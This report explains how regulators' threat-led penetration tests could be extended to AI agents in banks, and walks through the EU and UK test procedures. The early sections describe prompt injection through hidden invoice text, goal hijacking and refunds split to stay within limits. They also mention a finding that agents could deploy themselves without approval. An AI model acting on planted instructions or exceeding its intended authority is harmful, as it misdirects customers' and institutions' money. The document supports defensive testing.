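# Regulator-mandated adversarial testing of AI agents in financial institutions

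## What is an AI agent in a bank, and how can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools such as databases, email or payment interfaces. Banks, insurers and market operators now use agents, mostly for office work and programming. These agents read text written by outsiders, who can sometimes steer an agent's next action by wording that text carefully. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already require large institutions to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, known as threat-led penetration tests. The UK scheme dates from 2014, long before language models could operate software. Whether these tests can be extended to agents depends first on what an agent is and what goes wrong when someone attacks it.

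### The agent loop

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* defines agentic AI systems as ones that plan and complete multi-step tasks "at machine speed", using external tools with only light human supervision. These systems run in a fairly simple loop. One example is an agent that handles supplier invoices in a bank's accounts department.

1. Instruction: the bank's developers write a standing text, which tells the model to compare each invoice with its purchase order and to prepare a payment if the two agree.
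2. Reading: an invoice arrives by email, and the software around the model turns it into plain text and adds it below the instruction.
3. Choice of step: the model produces more text, in this case a short structured request that names a tool (the purchase-order database) and the order number to look up.
4. Tool call: the surrounding software checks that the agent may use this tool, then runs the query.
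5. Result: the software adds the database's answer to everything so far, and the model runs again on the whole of it.

The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. Processing an invoice might take four or five rounds, while a long programming job might take hundreds.

The model in an AI agent only produces text. Ordinary software acts on that text, for example by making a payment, using whatever credentials the bank has given the software. The same model can be harmless in one department and dangerous in another. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates Dubai's international financial centre, therefore focuses on what the deployed system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect.

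### Why instructions and data run together

Everything in the loop reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it:

P(next token | instruction, invoice, results so far)

The model processes the bank's instruction and the invoice as one sequence, and both affect the probabilities through the same calculation. Developers insert markers to show where the instruction ends and the document begins, and they train models to give the operator's words priority. These measures make a model less likely to follow a command planted in an invoice, but they cannot rule it out, because the model has no separate channel that carries only commands.

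Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. The fix is to send the program's own command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Nobody has an equally clean fix for language models, partly because an agent has to act on some of what it reads to be useful. An invoice with the line "pay by 30 June, quoting reference 4471" ought to change what the agent does. Even "please use our new account number" is sometimes an honest notice from a supplier who has changed banks, and its form alone does not distinguish it from fraud.

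Human clerks also fall for forged change-of-account letters. Firms guard against this mainly by procedure, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file. The equivalent for an agent is a fixed check outside the model. For example, payment software can refuse any account that is not on an approved list, whatever the model outputs. Such checks limit the damage from a successful attack but don't make the model better at recognising attacks.

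Whether an attack works depends partly on chance, because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. The same planted sentence may fail nine times and work on the tenth, and success rates vary widely with the model and its defences. The Bank of England cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that contrasts probabilistic AI systems with payment infrastructure, which usually has to produce predictable outcomes.

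### Injection, hijacking and unauthorised action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called direct when the attacker writes to the agent directly. For example, a customer types into a bank's chat window that the system is in maintenance mode and must display another account's transactions. The agent calls its account-lookup tool and displays them.

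Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's text arrives inside material that the agent reads while working. For example, a supplier's invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank details on file. A person glancing at the page doesn't see the instruction, but the agent receives it as plain text and updates the record. The attacker doesn't need an account with the bank or access to its network, only a way to get a document to the agent, and banks receive documents from strangers all day.

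Goal hijacking means replacing or altering the task an agent is pursuing, so that its later steps serve a different goal. Suppose a credit analyst asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a borrower's finances. A page on the borrower's website contains text stating that automated readers' task is to make the case for the loan. The agent then spends its remaining searches on favourable evidence, and each search looks ordinary in the logs.

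An unauthorised action is one that the institution did not intend the agent to take, whether or not its technical permissions allowed it. For example, a customer-service agent may be permitted to issue refunds of up to £500. If a customer asks for £4,000 in instalments and the agent issues eight refunds of £500, each refund is within its permissions, but the bank did not intend any of them. The Dubai Financial Services Authority makes the same distinction when it asks whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. Traditional access control checks only permissions, so the refund agent would pass an access review.

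These terms describe different parts of an attack and can all apply to one incident. Injection is how the attacker gets in, hijacking is the diversion of the agent's task, and the unauthorised action is what affects a customer's account or the bank's money. They can also occur separately. An attacker can change an agent's goal by giving it false facts, without injecting any instructions. An agent can also take an unauthorised action when there is no attacker. The Bank of England cites a May 2026 finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that leading internal AI agents plausibly had the means to launch deployments of themselves without approval, though they could not do so robustly. A test designed around a hostile outsider is poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure.

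### How much authority the agents have

What an attacker can gain depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Its permissions can be ranked from least to most autonomous: only reading, proposing actions for a person to carry out, acting once a person has approved, and acting alone.

The best evidence on financial firms' use of AI agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank runs this survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and they released the fourth edition on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey's categories match the ladder only roughly, since "decision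 support" covers both reading and proposing.

| Authority | What the agent may do | Nearest survey category | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only, or propose | Search and summarise, or draft an action for a person to carry out | Decision support | 80% |
| Act with approval | Take certain actions only after a person agrees | Conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act alone, within limits | Execute actions that fit predefined rules | Execution within predefined rules | 46% |
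| Act alone, broadly | Start and finish actions with little live human involvement | Broad autonomy | 2% |

The 2% is about two of the 105 firms. The 46% of firms whose agents execute actions under preset rules matter more for understanding attacks, because an attacker can do harm without breaking those rules, as in the refund example. The percentages come from the firms' own answers, and a firm can appear in several rows. They count firms, so they don't measure how many agents a firm runs or how much money any agent can move.

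Firms have mostly given agents modest tasks so far. DIGIT reports that productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article of 13 November, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades. The Bank of England likewise found in July that trading firms used more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats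 to the financial system as a whole, still considered agents rare in systemically important functions.

Figures from outside the UK are less precise. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a worldwide survey. According to Retail Banker International, its headline result is that 52% of financial firms are "already experimenting with agentic AI". Experimenting could mean a pilot on one desk, so this figure neither confirms nor contradicts the UK's 80%.

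An agent with limited authority to act can still cause harm. An agent that can read client files and open web pages can leak the files if planted text gets it to request a web address containing client data. A coding agent doesn't make payments, but it reads error reports and software packages from outside and writes code that may end up in the payment system. Where a person approves each step, that person often sees only the agent's summary of what it is about to do, and an attacker who controls the agent can influence that summary.

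Human approval may also become rarer. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that AI capabilities appear to be accelerating. She also said that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic, as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank said it expects the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms deploy more advanced AI. The Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, and in November it called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

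The controls that firms report are uneven. In the October survey, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic system reviews, according to DIGIT. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. Many banks would therefore struggle to predict from their own records how an agent would behave under attack, which is a reason to test agents with simulated attacks.

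### What a threat-led penetration test is

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a covert, intelligence-based simulated attack on an institution's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial entities to undergo these tests since January 2025. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190 sets out the detailed rules, which follow the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework. The UK regulators' counterpart is called CBEST. The test targets a critical or important function, meaning an activity whose disruption would seriously harm the institution or its customers. An outside threat intelligence provider identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the testers, or red team, carry out the attack in fixed stages. The institution's defenders, the blue team, do not know that a test is under way. A few insiders, the control team, manage the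 test, and a test manager from the responsible authority oversees it.

### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

In such a test, AI can be the attacker's tool or the target. Criminals or hostile states may use AI to attack a bank, for instance to find flaws in its software or to write convincing emails to its staff. Someone may also attack the bank's own AI, and may do so without using any AI, since the white text on the invoice takes a minute to type.

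Most of what authorities published on AI and cyber risk in 2026 concerns attackers who use AI. The Bank of England's July report has a chapter on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and most of it is about such attackers. According to the chapter, the latest models completed both of the harder simulated network attacks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, though the networks were small and had no defenders. Models have also found software flaws, including 23,019 candidates that Anthropic had identified in open-source software by 22 May. The chapter's scenarios for the financial system depend on how fast these abilities improve and spread to malicious actors, and how fast firms adapt. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had issued a joint statement with practical steps for firms on governance, vulnerability management, third parties, protection, and response and recovery.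 Of these steps, access management (part of protection) would probably help most with the invoice agent, since it limits what a hijacked agent can reach. Faster patching would help little, because the planted sentence exploits no bug that a supplier could patch.

Official statements about firms' own agents tend to address risks other than attack. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment focuses on many agents reacting to similar information and speeding up movements of deposits and investments, which could leave firms and regulators less time to respond. That could happen even if each agent works exactly as its owner intended. In the same month, the FCA set out when technology companies whose agents arrange loans or payments for consumers could come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*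 (2026). A separate problem arises when customers send agents into their own accounts, because the bank is then dealing with someone else's agent. Hale (2026) reported on this in October in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

A paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority comes closer. It has one chapter on AI-enabled threats and another on controlling a firm's own agents, though it states that it is neither policy nor guidance.

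The difference affects what a test covers. The Bank of England is working to build "AI scenarios" into its cyber and operational tests, and expects that work to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through their suppliers. A red team could run such a scenario in full, using the best models available, without sending a document to any of the tested bank's agents. The bank would learn how its servers and staff hold up against a faster attacker, but would have no new evidence about whether a stranger's invoice can get an agent to redirect its payments.

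## How does a mandated threat-led test run today?

The rules of the test, and what the bank and its supervisor agree before the attack begins, determine whether a red team ever sends a document to one of the bank's AI agents. Under the EU's rules, which are the most detailed, a test takes more than a year from the first letter to the final certificate, and the attack takes up only about a fifth of that time.

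### Which EU rules are binding

An EU test follows two binding laws and a handbook. Under DORA, an institution that its authority has selected must undergo a TLPT at least every three years, unless the authority sets another interval. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the TLPT standards. These apply in every member state without national legislation and entered into force on 8 July 2025, almost six months after DORA began to apply.

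The handbook is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018 as a scheme that national authorities could choose to adopt. The current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). DORA required the standards to follow TIBER-EU, so the two match closely in roles, phases and deadlines.

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which is for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, DORA and the standards set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU describes how to do it. Only DORA and the standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU. If a bank volunteers for an extra TIBER test, that test does not count towards its mandatory one.

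The ECB could add advice on AI agents to its handbook without legislation, but making an agent scenario compulsory would probably require amending the Commission's regulation.

### Which institutions must undergo a test

DORA covers most of the financial sector, but the duty to run a TLPT falls on a much smaller group. Kitahara (2025), in *Study on the effective conduct of TLPT by financial institutions*, a paper from the research institute of Japan's financial regulator, overstates the duty by describing it as in effect mandatory for every institution under DORA. The thresholds in the standards are high:

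- Banks: those that regulators class as systemically important, globally or nationally, and those that belong to such an institution.
- Payment institutions: more than €150 billion in payments in each of the previous two calendar years.
- Electronic money institutions: the same payment threshold, or more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, again in each of two years.
- Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns securities, and central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller: all of them.
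- Electronic trading venues: the largest in their country by turnover in a class of instrument such as shares or derivatives, or more than 5% of EU turnover in shares, bonds or derivatives, two years running.
- Insurers: more than €1.5 billion in gross premiums and more than €10 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for future claims), with a further test of national market share for life insurers. An insurer in this group must also pass one higher bar, which is €3 billion in premiums, €30 billion in provisions or 10% of the assets of its country's insurers.

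These thresholds are defaults, and an authority can depart from them. It can exempt an institution whose impact or technology risk does not justify a test. It can also add other kinds of firm after an overall assessment, and the European Commission mentions crypto-asset providers as newcomers to consider. A small lender that ran most of its business through AI agents would not have to be tested unless its authority added it.

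The ECB is the responsible authority for the large banks it supervises directly. It can delegate the day-to-day oversight of a test to a specialist team at a national central bank or supervisor.

### The first six months

A systemically important bank in the euro area that makes payments for millions of customers, for example, doesn't choose the date of its test. The process starts when the authority sends a written notification to a contact person the bank has already named. The authority also appoints a test manager and at least one alternate. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep these people out of the bank's ordinary supervision during the test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

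Within three months the bank sends in its initiation documents. They contain a project plan, the name of the control team's leader, the secure channels everyone will use, a code name for the test, and a statement of whether the testers will be the bank's own staff or outsiders. After the authority validates the documents, the bank assembles the rest of the control team. The authority also validates the team's membership and any later changes to it.

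The control team now hires a threat intelligence provider and testers. The standards set minimum experience for both, and the bank may not sign a contract if the authority considers a candidate non-compliant. The control team also assesses the risks of attacking live systems, such as a crash, corrupted data or a leak. If the authority finds the safeguards inadequate, the team must revise them before testing starts.

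The scope specification, the most important document, is due within six months of the notification. It lists every critical or important function the bank has identified and gives a reason for each one the test will leave out. For each function in scope, it names the supporting systems, any outside suppliers of those systems, and one or more preliminary flags. A flag is a target agreed in advance that the testers try to reach, and it must correspond to a security property. For the payments function, one flag might be to create a payment order that no employee has approved (integrity), and another might be to copy a file of customer transactions (confidentiality).

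The bank selects the functions to test by their importance to its own business and to the financial system. Symbolic or political status can also count. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers ten functions the practical maximum for one test. The bank's management body approves the scope before the authority does.

The scope restricts which flags the testers pursue more than how they reach them. Under TIBER-EU, the testers may use any part of the bank's technical infrastructure as an entry point or a stepping stone to the systems in scope. In a test of customer payments, they could therefore use an agent that reads supplier invoices, even if nobody had listed it as a critical system, provided that it gave them a route to the payment systems.

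### Choosing the attackers to imitate

Once the authority has approved the scope, the threat intelligence provider spends about four weeks studying the bank from the outside. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, exposed software, and employees' posts that a criminal could exploit. It also studies who might attack the bank, their motives and their usual methods. A real attacker may have months for this and can break the law, so the bank may partly offset these advantages by giving the provider technical overviews, its own threat assessments and accounts of recent attacks.

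The provider then proposes a range of scenarios. These must differ in their attackers and methods, and together they must target every function in scope. The leader of the control team selects at least three, after hearing the test manager's views and the testers' judgement of what is feasible. One of them may be based on a future or even fictional threat. The provider's final report must include a scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information, although one scenario can do more than one of these. The authority approves the report.

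The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan, and the ECB expects this to take another two or three weeks. The plan lists permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. It sets out the expected route to each flag and a schedule for getting in, moving through the network and getting out. Both the control team and the authority must approve the plan before the attack begins.

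The plan also provides for leg-ups, which are help for testers who are stuck. If three weeks of phishing emails fail to get the testers into our bank, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's account so they can spend the remaining time on the internal network. The ECB rules out leg-ups that directly hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The testers must record every leg-up in their report, because a breach that began with one is weaker evidence about the bank's outer defences.

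### Twelve weeks on live systems

The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the testers attack live systems that customers are using. An attack usually starts with reconnaissance and preparation. The testers then take control of a first machine by delivering something to the target, such as an email with a malicious attachment. From there they move towards more valuable systems until they reach a flag or run out of time. They may run the scenarios one after another or at the same time.

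If an attack route in the approved plan is blocked, the ECB expects the testers to find another, as a capable criminal would. Changes to the plan still need approval from the leader of the control team and the test managers, who receive a progress report at least once a week.

Throughout the test, the testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, alter data in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt a critical function. They can therefore show that they could have stopped payments, but they must not stop them. The ECB also wants contracts to forbid blackmail, threats and bribery.

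The leader of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens data, assets or critical services. If the covert test cannot continue, the authority may allow the bank to switch to limited purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together. The time spent on purple teaming counts towards the twelve weeks, but the European Commission treats this option as a last resort.

### After the attack

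When the active phase ends, the leader of the control team tells the defenders that the intrusion was a test. The testers have four weeks to deliver a report on the flags they reached and missed, the routes and techniques that worked or failed, and the weaknesses they found. The defenders then write their own report, which is due within ten weeks of the end of the active phase. For each step of the attack, they list what they detected and the log entries that prove it.

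Testers and defenders must also complete two joint exercises in the same ten weeks. In the replay, they go through the attack step by step and compare what each side did. In the purple teaming that follows, they explore other routes and anything the testers could not try during the covert phase. The ECB recommends holding both exercises once the defenders' report is largely complete, which leaves little spare time at the end.

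The authority checks that both reports contain the required information and notifies the bank. Within eight weeks of that notice, the bank must deliver a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. The plan gives the root cause of each shortcoming, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Under the standards, the authority approves the summary but only receives the plan, whereas under TIBER-EU it approves both.

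Finally, the authority issues an attestation certifying that the bank went through a proper test. It records the dates, the functions in scope, the number of days of active testing and the documents the authority examined. The required contents do not include flags captured or attacks detected. A bank can receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag, and the ECB says there is no "pass or fail".

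### Adding up the weeks

| Stage | Time in the sum | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 26 weeks | Validates the initiation documents and control team, approves the scope, can reject providers and send back the risk assessment |
| Threat intelligence | 4 weeks | Approves the threat intelligence report |
| Test plan | Not included | Approves the plan jointly with the control team |
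| Active attack | 12 weeks | Approves changes to the plan and extra leg-ups, validates measures for continuing after detection |
| Reports, replay and purple teaming | 10 weeks | Checks that both reports are complete |
| Summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks | Approves the summary, receives the plan |
| Attestation | Not included | Issues the attestation |

The total is 26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 60 weeks. This is only a rough guide, because the times for preparation and closure are upper limits, the twelve weeks of attack are a minimum, and the four weeks of threat intelligence are what the Commission considers typical. A bank that prepares quickly could finish sooner.

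Delay seems more likely, though. The sum leaves out the time needed to write the test plan and wait for approvals, and the standards set no deadline for the authority's decisions. With the ECB's higher estimates for threat intelligence (six weeks) and the test plan (three weeks), the total reaches 65 weeks, not counting any wait for approval. A bank on a three-year cycle would spend more than a third of each cycle in a test.

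Mandated tests are slow compared with how quickly AI products change. At least four months pass between the approval of the scope and the end of the attack, and a supplier may replace the model behind an agent in that time. Under the standards, however, the control team lead and the test managers can approve changes to the scope, the target systems or the flags during the attack.

### Why the defenders don't know

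A TLPT is covert because it tests the bank's staff as well as its systems. Security staff who expected an attack would watch their screens more closely than usual, and the test would reveal little about how they respond to a real one. The European Commission gives this as the reason for limiting knowledge of the test to the authority, the bank's management body and control team, and the people who supply the intelligence and carry out the attack. They refer to the test by its code name where possible.

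The rule also covers the staff of the bank's technology suppliers. The control team must consult the test managers before it involves any defender. Other bank staff may learn of the test only for a compelling reason and with the test managers' agreement.

Keeping the test secret takes planning. Suppose an analyst at our bank notices the intruders in week five, takes them for criminals and raises the alarm. Someone on the control team has to be senior enough in the escalation chain to hear about it before a colleague calls the police or takes the payment system offline. The control team then proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, perhaps by replacing the scenario the analyst spotted with another, and the test manager has to validate the proposal. Defenders who believe they face a real attack can cause damage themselves, so the bank has to include their likely reactions in its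 risk assessment.

According to the ECB, a test manager who learns of a breach of the test's secrecy will escalate it, treat the conditions for the bank's attestation as unmet, or both. If a test doesn't meet the legal requirements, the ECB may end it and demand a new one. The bank can still finish the failed test for its own benefit, but that test would not count.

Without such pressure, some firms do tell their defenders about the test in advance. Kitahara reports that this happened at some of the banks whose cases Japan's Financial Services Agency collected in its 2023 business year, and that others skipped threat intelligence or the assessment of the defenders for lack of budget. Japanese regulators have no attestation to withhold, though cost and inexperience may explain as much of this as the absence of a legal duty.

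### What an ordinary penetration test leaves out

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in one system or environment, often with the knowledge of the people who run it. They might spend two weeks on our bank's payment gateway and report that it accepts an outdated form of encryption. Such a test is useful and far cheaper than a TLPT. Kitahara says a TLPT is typically the most complex and costly kind of technical security test, partly because it adds threat intelligence and an assessment of the defenders.

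A TLPT tests whether a particular kind of attacker could reach something important from outside the organisation, and whether anyone would notice. Instead of exploiting the outdated encryption, the testers may get in through a helpdesk employee who resets a password over the phone. They may then find an old account with too many privileges and use it to reach the payment system without exploiting any flaw in its software, a route that only a test of the whole organisation would reveal.

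However, testers with a few months and several flags to reach have little reason to examine any one system thoroughly. If they found the invoice agent, they would probably use it only if it offered the easiest way forward. A specialist with a copy of the same agent could try a thousand differently worded invoices in an afternoon and would learn much more about how often it fails.

Not everyone agrees that the attack must take place on live systems. Kitahara notes that a framework from the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, allows testers to run the riskier steps outside working hours or on separate systems. This is safer, but Kitahara adds that separate systems may not have the same level of security as live ones, and that testing on them may give a different picture of the defenders.

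### Comparable schemes elsewhere

The UK's CBEST came first, and TIBER-EU drew on it. A CBEST test begins with a letter from the regulator, after which the firm has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lists four phases of roughly 6, 10, 14 and 4 weeks, or 34 weeks in total, although the regulators find that a whole project takes 9 to 12 months on average. The EU's 60-week process is longer mainly because a European bank may take six months to prepare.

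Under CBEST, the regulator identifies the important business services to test, which are the UK counterpart of critical functions, and the firm then proposes the systems that support them. In the EU, the bank makes the first selection and the authority approves it. The UK providers also assess the firm's threat intelligence and its ability to detect and respond to attacks. They do this after the attack so that their questions don't alert anyone. The firm cannot vet the results before the regulator sees them. If a firm warns its security staff or leaves a vulnerable system out of scope to get a better result, the providers are supposed to report it.

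It is less clear whether CBEST is legally mandatory. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the web edition of the same guide, says firms undertake a test when the regulator requests one, either within the supervisory cycle or after an incident. Firms can also ask for one themselves. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes the tests as a requirement for systemically important firms. The difference may matter little in practice, since few large banks would refuse a request from their supervisor.

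STAR-FS is a similar scheme for UK firms that are not systemically important. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), the firm runs the test itself, using providers accredited by CREST, a professional body for security testing companies. Supervisors can recognise the test as one of their own assessments if the firm notifies them, lets them comment on the scope and sends them the remediation plan. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) encourages more firms to use STAR-FS.

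| Scheme | Legal force | Who undergoes it | Who tests | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DORA | Binding law | Institutions above the thresholds, subject to the authority's assessment | External testers, or internal ones with approval; external only for the large banks under the ECB | At least every three years |
| UK, CBEST | Regulator's request | Systemically important firms and market infrastructure | Accredited external providers | On request, in the supervisory cycle or after an incident |
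| UK, STAR-FS | Encouraged | Other financial firms | Accredited external providers | When the firm starts one |
| Hong Kong, iCAST | Required by risk rating | Banks with a high or medium inherent risk rating | – | – |
| Australia, CORIE | Programme guide from the Council of Financial Regulators | Financial institutions, including market infrastructure | – | – |
| Japan | No mandate; "desirable" in official guidelines | So far mainly large institutions | Mostly outside security companies | "Regularly" |
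| United States | No national scheme in Kitahara's overview; New York mandates ordinary penetration tests | Firms under New York's financial regulator, with exemptions for small ones | Qualified internal or external testers | At least yearly |

The entries for Hong Kong, Australia and Japan come from Kitahara and describe the position in July 2025. A dash means that Kitahara's overview of foreign schemes gives no detail on that point. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority devised iCAST in 2016, two years after CBEST. iCAST is the only scheme in the table that ties the duty to test to a bank's risk rating. Australia's CORIE adds a tabletop crisis exercise to test the senior executives who would have to decide whether to shut a system down.

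Japan's October 2024 guidelines describe much the same test as the European rules, using threat intelligence against live systems without warning the defenders, but Japanese banks may decide not to run it. The Financial Services Agency has tried to make that choice easier for regional banks through a pilot project that shared threat intelligence among them, reducing the cost for each.

Kitahara's abstract describes the United States and Europe as more advanced than Japan, but the paper's overview of schemes led by authorities includes no American one. New York State's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, as amended in 2023, requires penetration testing at least once a year. These are ordinary penetration tests, without the threat intelligence or secrecy of the EU's TLPTs, so their annual schedule is not comparable with the TLPTs' three-year cycle.

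The schemes also differ in how much they require. CREST published general guidance for financial institutions and supervisors in June 2026. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) reports that the guidance sets a minimum of two scenarios. The EU minimum is three. An international bank that wants one test to satisfy several regulators therefore has to plan for the strictest of them. The UK regulators will recognise a joint test with foreign authorities as a CBEST only if it meets their own minimum criteria.

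## Do any rules already require AI agents to be attacked in tests?

No law in the EU or the UK expressly requires banks to have their AI agents attacked in tests. But DORA's testing rules are broad enough to cover many agents, so a supervisor could probably require such a test without new legislation. There is little sign so far that supervisors want to. Outside the EU and the UK, the rules that mention attacks on a firm's own AI are mostly advisory.

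### Does an agent count as an ICT system under DORA?

Articles 24 to 26 of DORA require firms to test their "ICT systems" (information and communication technology). DORA does not define that phrase, but it adopts the definition of "network and information system" from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. This definition covers any device, or group of connected devices, that processes digital data automatically under a program. DORA defines an "ICT asset" as any software or hardware in such a system.

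The invoice agent fits these definitions because it is software that runs on servers and processes data automatically. The definitions do not depend on how a program arrives at its output, so they apply even though a language model picks the next step by probability rather than by fixed rules, as older software did.

If an agent is an ICT system, it can fall under the following duties:

- Article 24: at least once a year, a firm must run appropriate tests on all ICT systems and applications that support a critical or important function. Only microenterprises are exempt, so the duty reaches many firms that will never undergo a TLPT.
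- Article 25: the firm chooses from a long list of examples, which runs from questionnaires and vulnerability scans to scenario-based tests and penetration tests.
- Article 26: a firm selected for a TLPT must identify all the relevant "ICT systems, processes and technologies" behind its critical or important functions. The test must cover several or all of those functions.

Under the wording of Article 26, a bank would find it hard to exempt its agent by arguing that it is just a feature of another product, because a feature is still a technology that supports the function.

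### The case against that reading

A bank's lawyers would do better to argue about the function an agent supports than about the system. A bank could pay its stationery supplier a week late without any customer noticing, so the accounts department's invoice agent probably doesn't support a critical or important function. An agent that reviews customers' payments for fraud and releases the ones it classifies as safe clearly does. Coding agents are harder to place. They write software that may later run in the payment system, but a bank could argue that they support its developers and that only the finished software supports payments. Since UK firms use agents mostly for productivity and coding, this argument would keep a large share of today's agents off the list.

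Some attacks on agents are also hard to fit into DORA's idea of security, which covers the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and services. Each flag in a TLPT has to correspond to one of these properties. Altering bank details obviously breaches integrity. It is less obvious which property is breached when the refund agent pays out £4,000 in eight permitted instalments, because the ledger records every refund correctly, no data leaks and no service stops. A service does seem to lose its integrity once an outsider is steering it, but this uses the word more broadly than security teams usually do.

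A TLPT has to imitate attackers who pose a genuine threat, but the TLPT standards allow one scenario to rest on a future or even fictional threat. This exception weakens another objection a bank could raise to a scenario, that nobody has shown that criminals attack banks' agents.

Finally, the TLPT standards do not mention AI. This is poor evidence that agents are excluded, since the standards are meant to apply to whatever technology a bank uses. But the omission means that nothing prompts a bank writing its scope specification to check which of the listed systems now contain an agent.

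The case for including an agent is stronger than the case against if the agent can change something within a function already in scope. The authority approves the scope and could reasonably send back a specification that left such an agent out. But even if the agent is included, the testers could reach their flags by another route and never send it a document. To ensure that the testers attack the agent, the bank and the authority would have to agree on a flag that requires it, such as getting the fraud-review agent to release a payment it should have held.

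The yearly tests under Article 24 may matter more than the TLPT. They happen three times as often, apply to far more firms and let specialists concentrate on one system. However, the tests only have to be "appropriate". A firm could scan the agent's server for outdated software and record that as its test for the year, even though the scan would not show whether a sentence in an invoice can make the agent redirect a payment. A supervisor could argue, without a new rule, that a test is not appropriate if it cannot find a system's best-known weakness.

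### CBEST depends on the regulator's request

The legal argument is shorter in the UK because CBEST rests mainly on a request from the regulator, so there is no statutory phrase like "ICT system" to interpret. The regulator and the firm can discuss an agent like any other system when they settle the scope. The UK's operational resilience rules also require firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each important business service needs. A firm that has done this properly will already have mapped its customer-facing agents.

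The same informality means that no clause obliges a firm to include an agent, or a regulator to ask for one. Important business services are defined as services to outside clients that could cause intolerable harm if disrupted, so internal work such as payroll or paying suppliers doesn't count. As in the EU, a test would include the invoice agent only if the testers used it as a way in.

UK regulators have so far avoided writing rules specifically for AI. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026, the Bank of England described its approach as technology-agnostic. Its 2023 principles for managing model risk apply to all models, though the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Many firms that responded to an earlier discussion paper saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. The Bank added that it was keeping under review whether AI needed further guardrails.

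### The EU AI Act and attacks on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the problem. Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction that makes an agent change a payee is clearly an attempt to alter its outputs.

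The article does not cover most bank agents. In financial services, the Act's list of high-risk uses mainly covers judging individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. It explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A tool that scores applicants for a £500 overdraft is therefore high-risk, but an agent that reviews payments, writes code or reads invoices is not high-risk under these headings, even if it can move large sums.

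Article 15 also sets a performance requirement without prescribing a particular test. It applies to the system's provider, which may be the bank if it builds the system and puts it into service under its own name. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity but can decide how to demonstrate it, and a laboratory test on a copy might be enough. The article does not require a covert attack, a test on a live system or a test manager from the authority.

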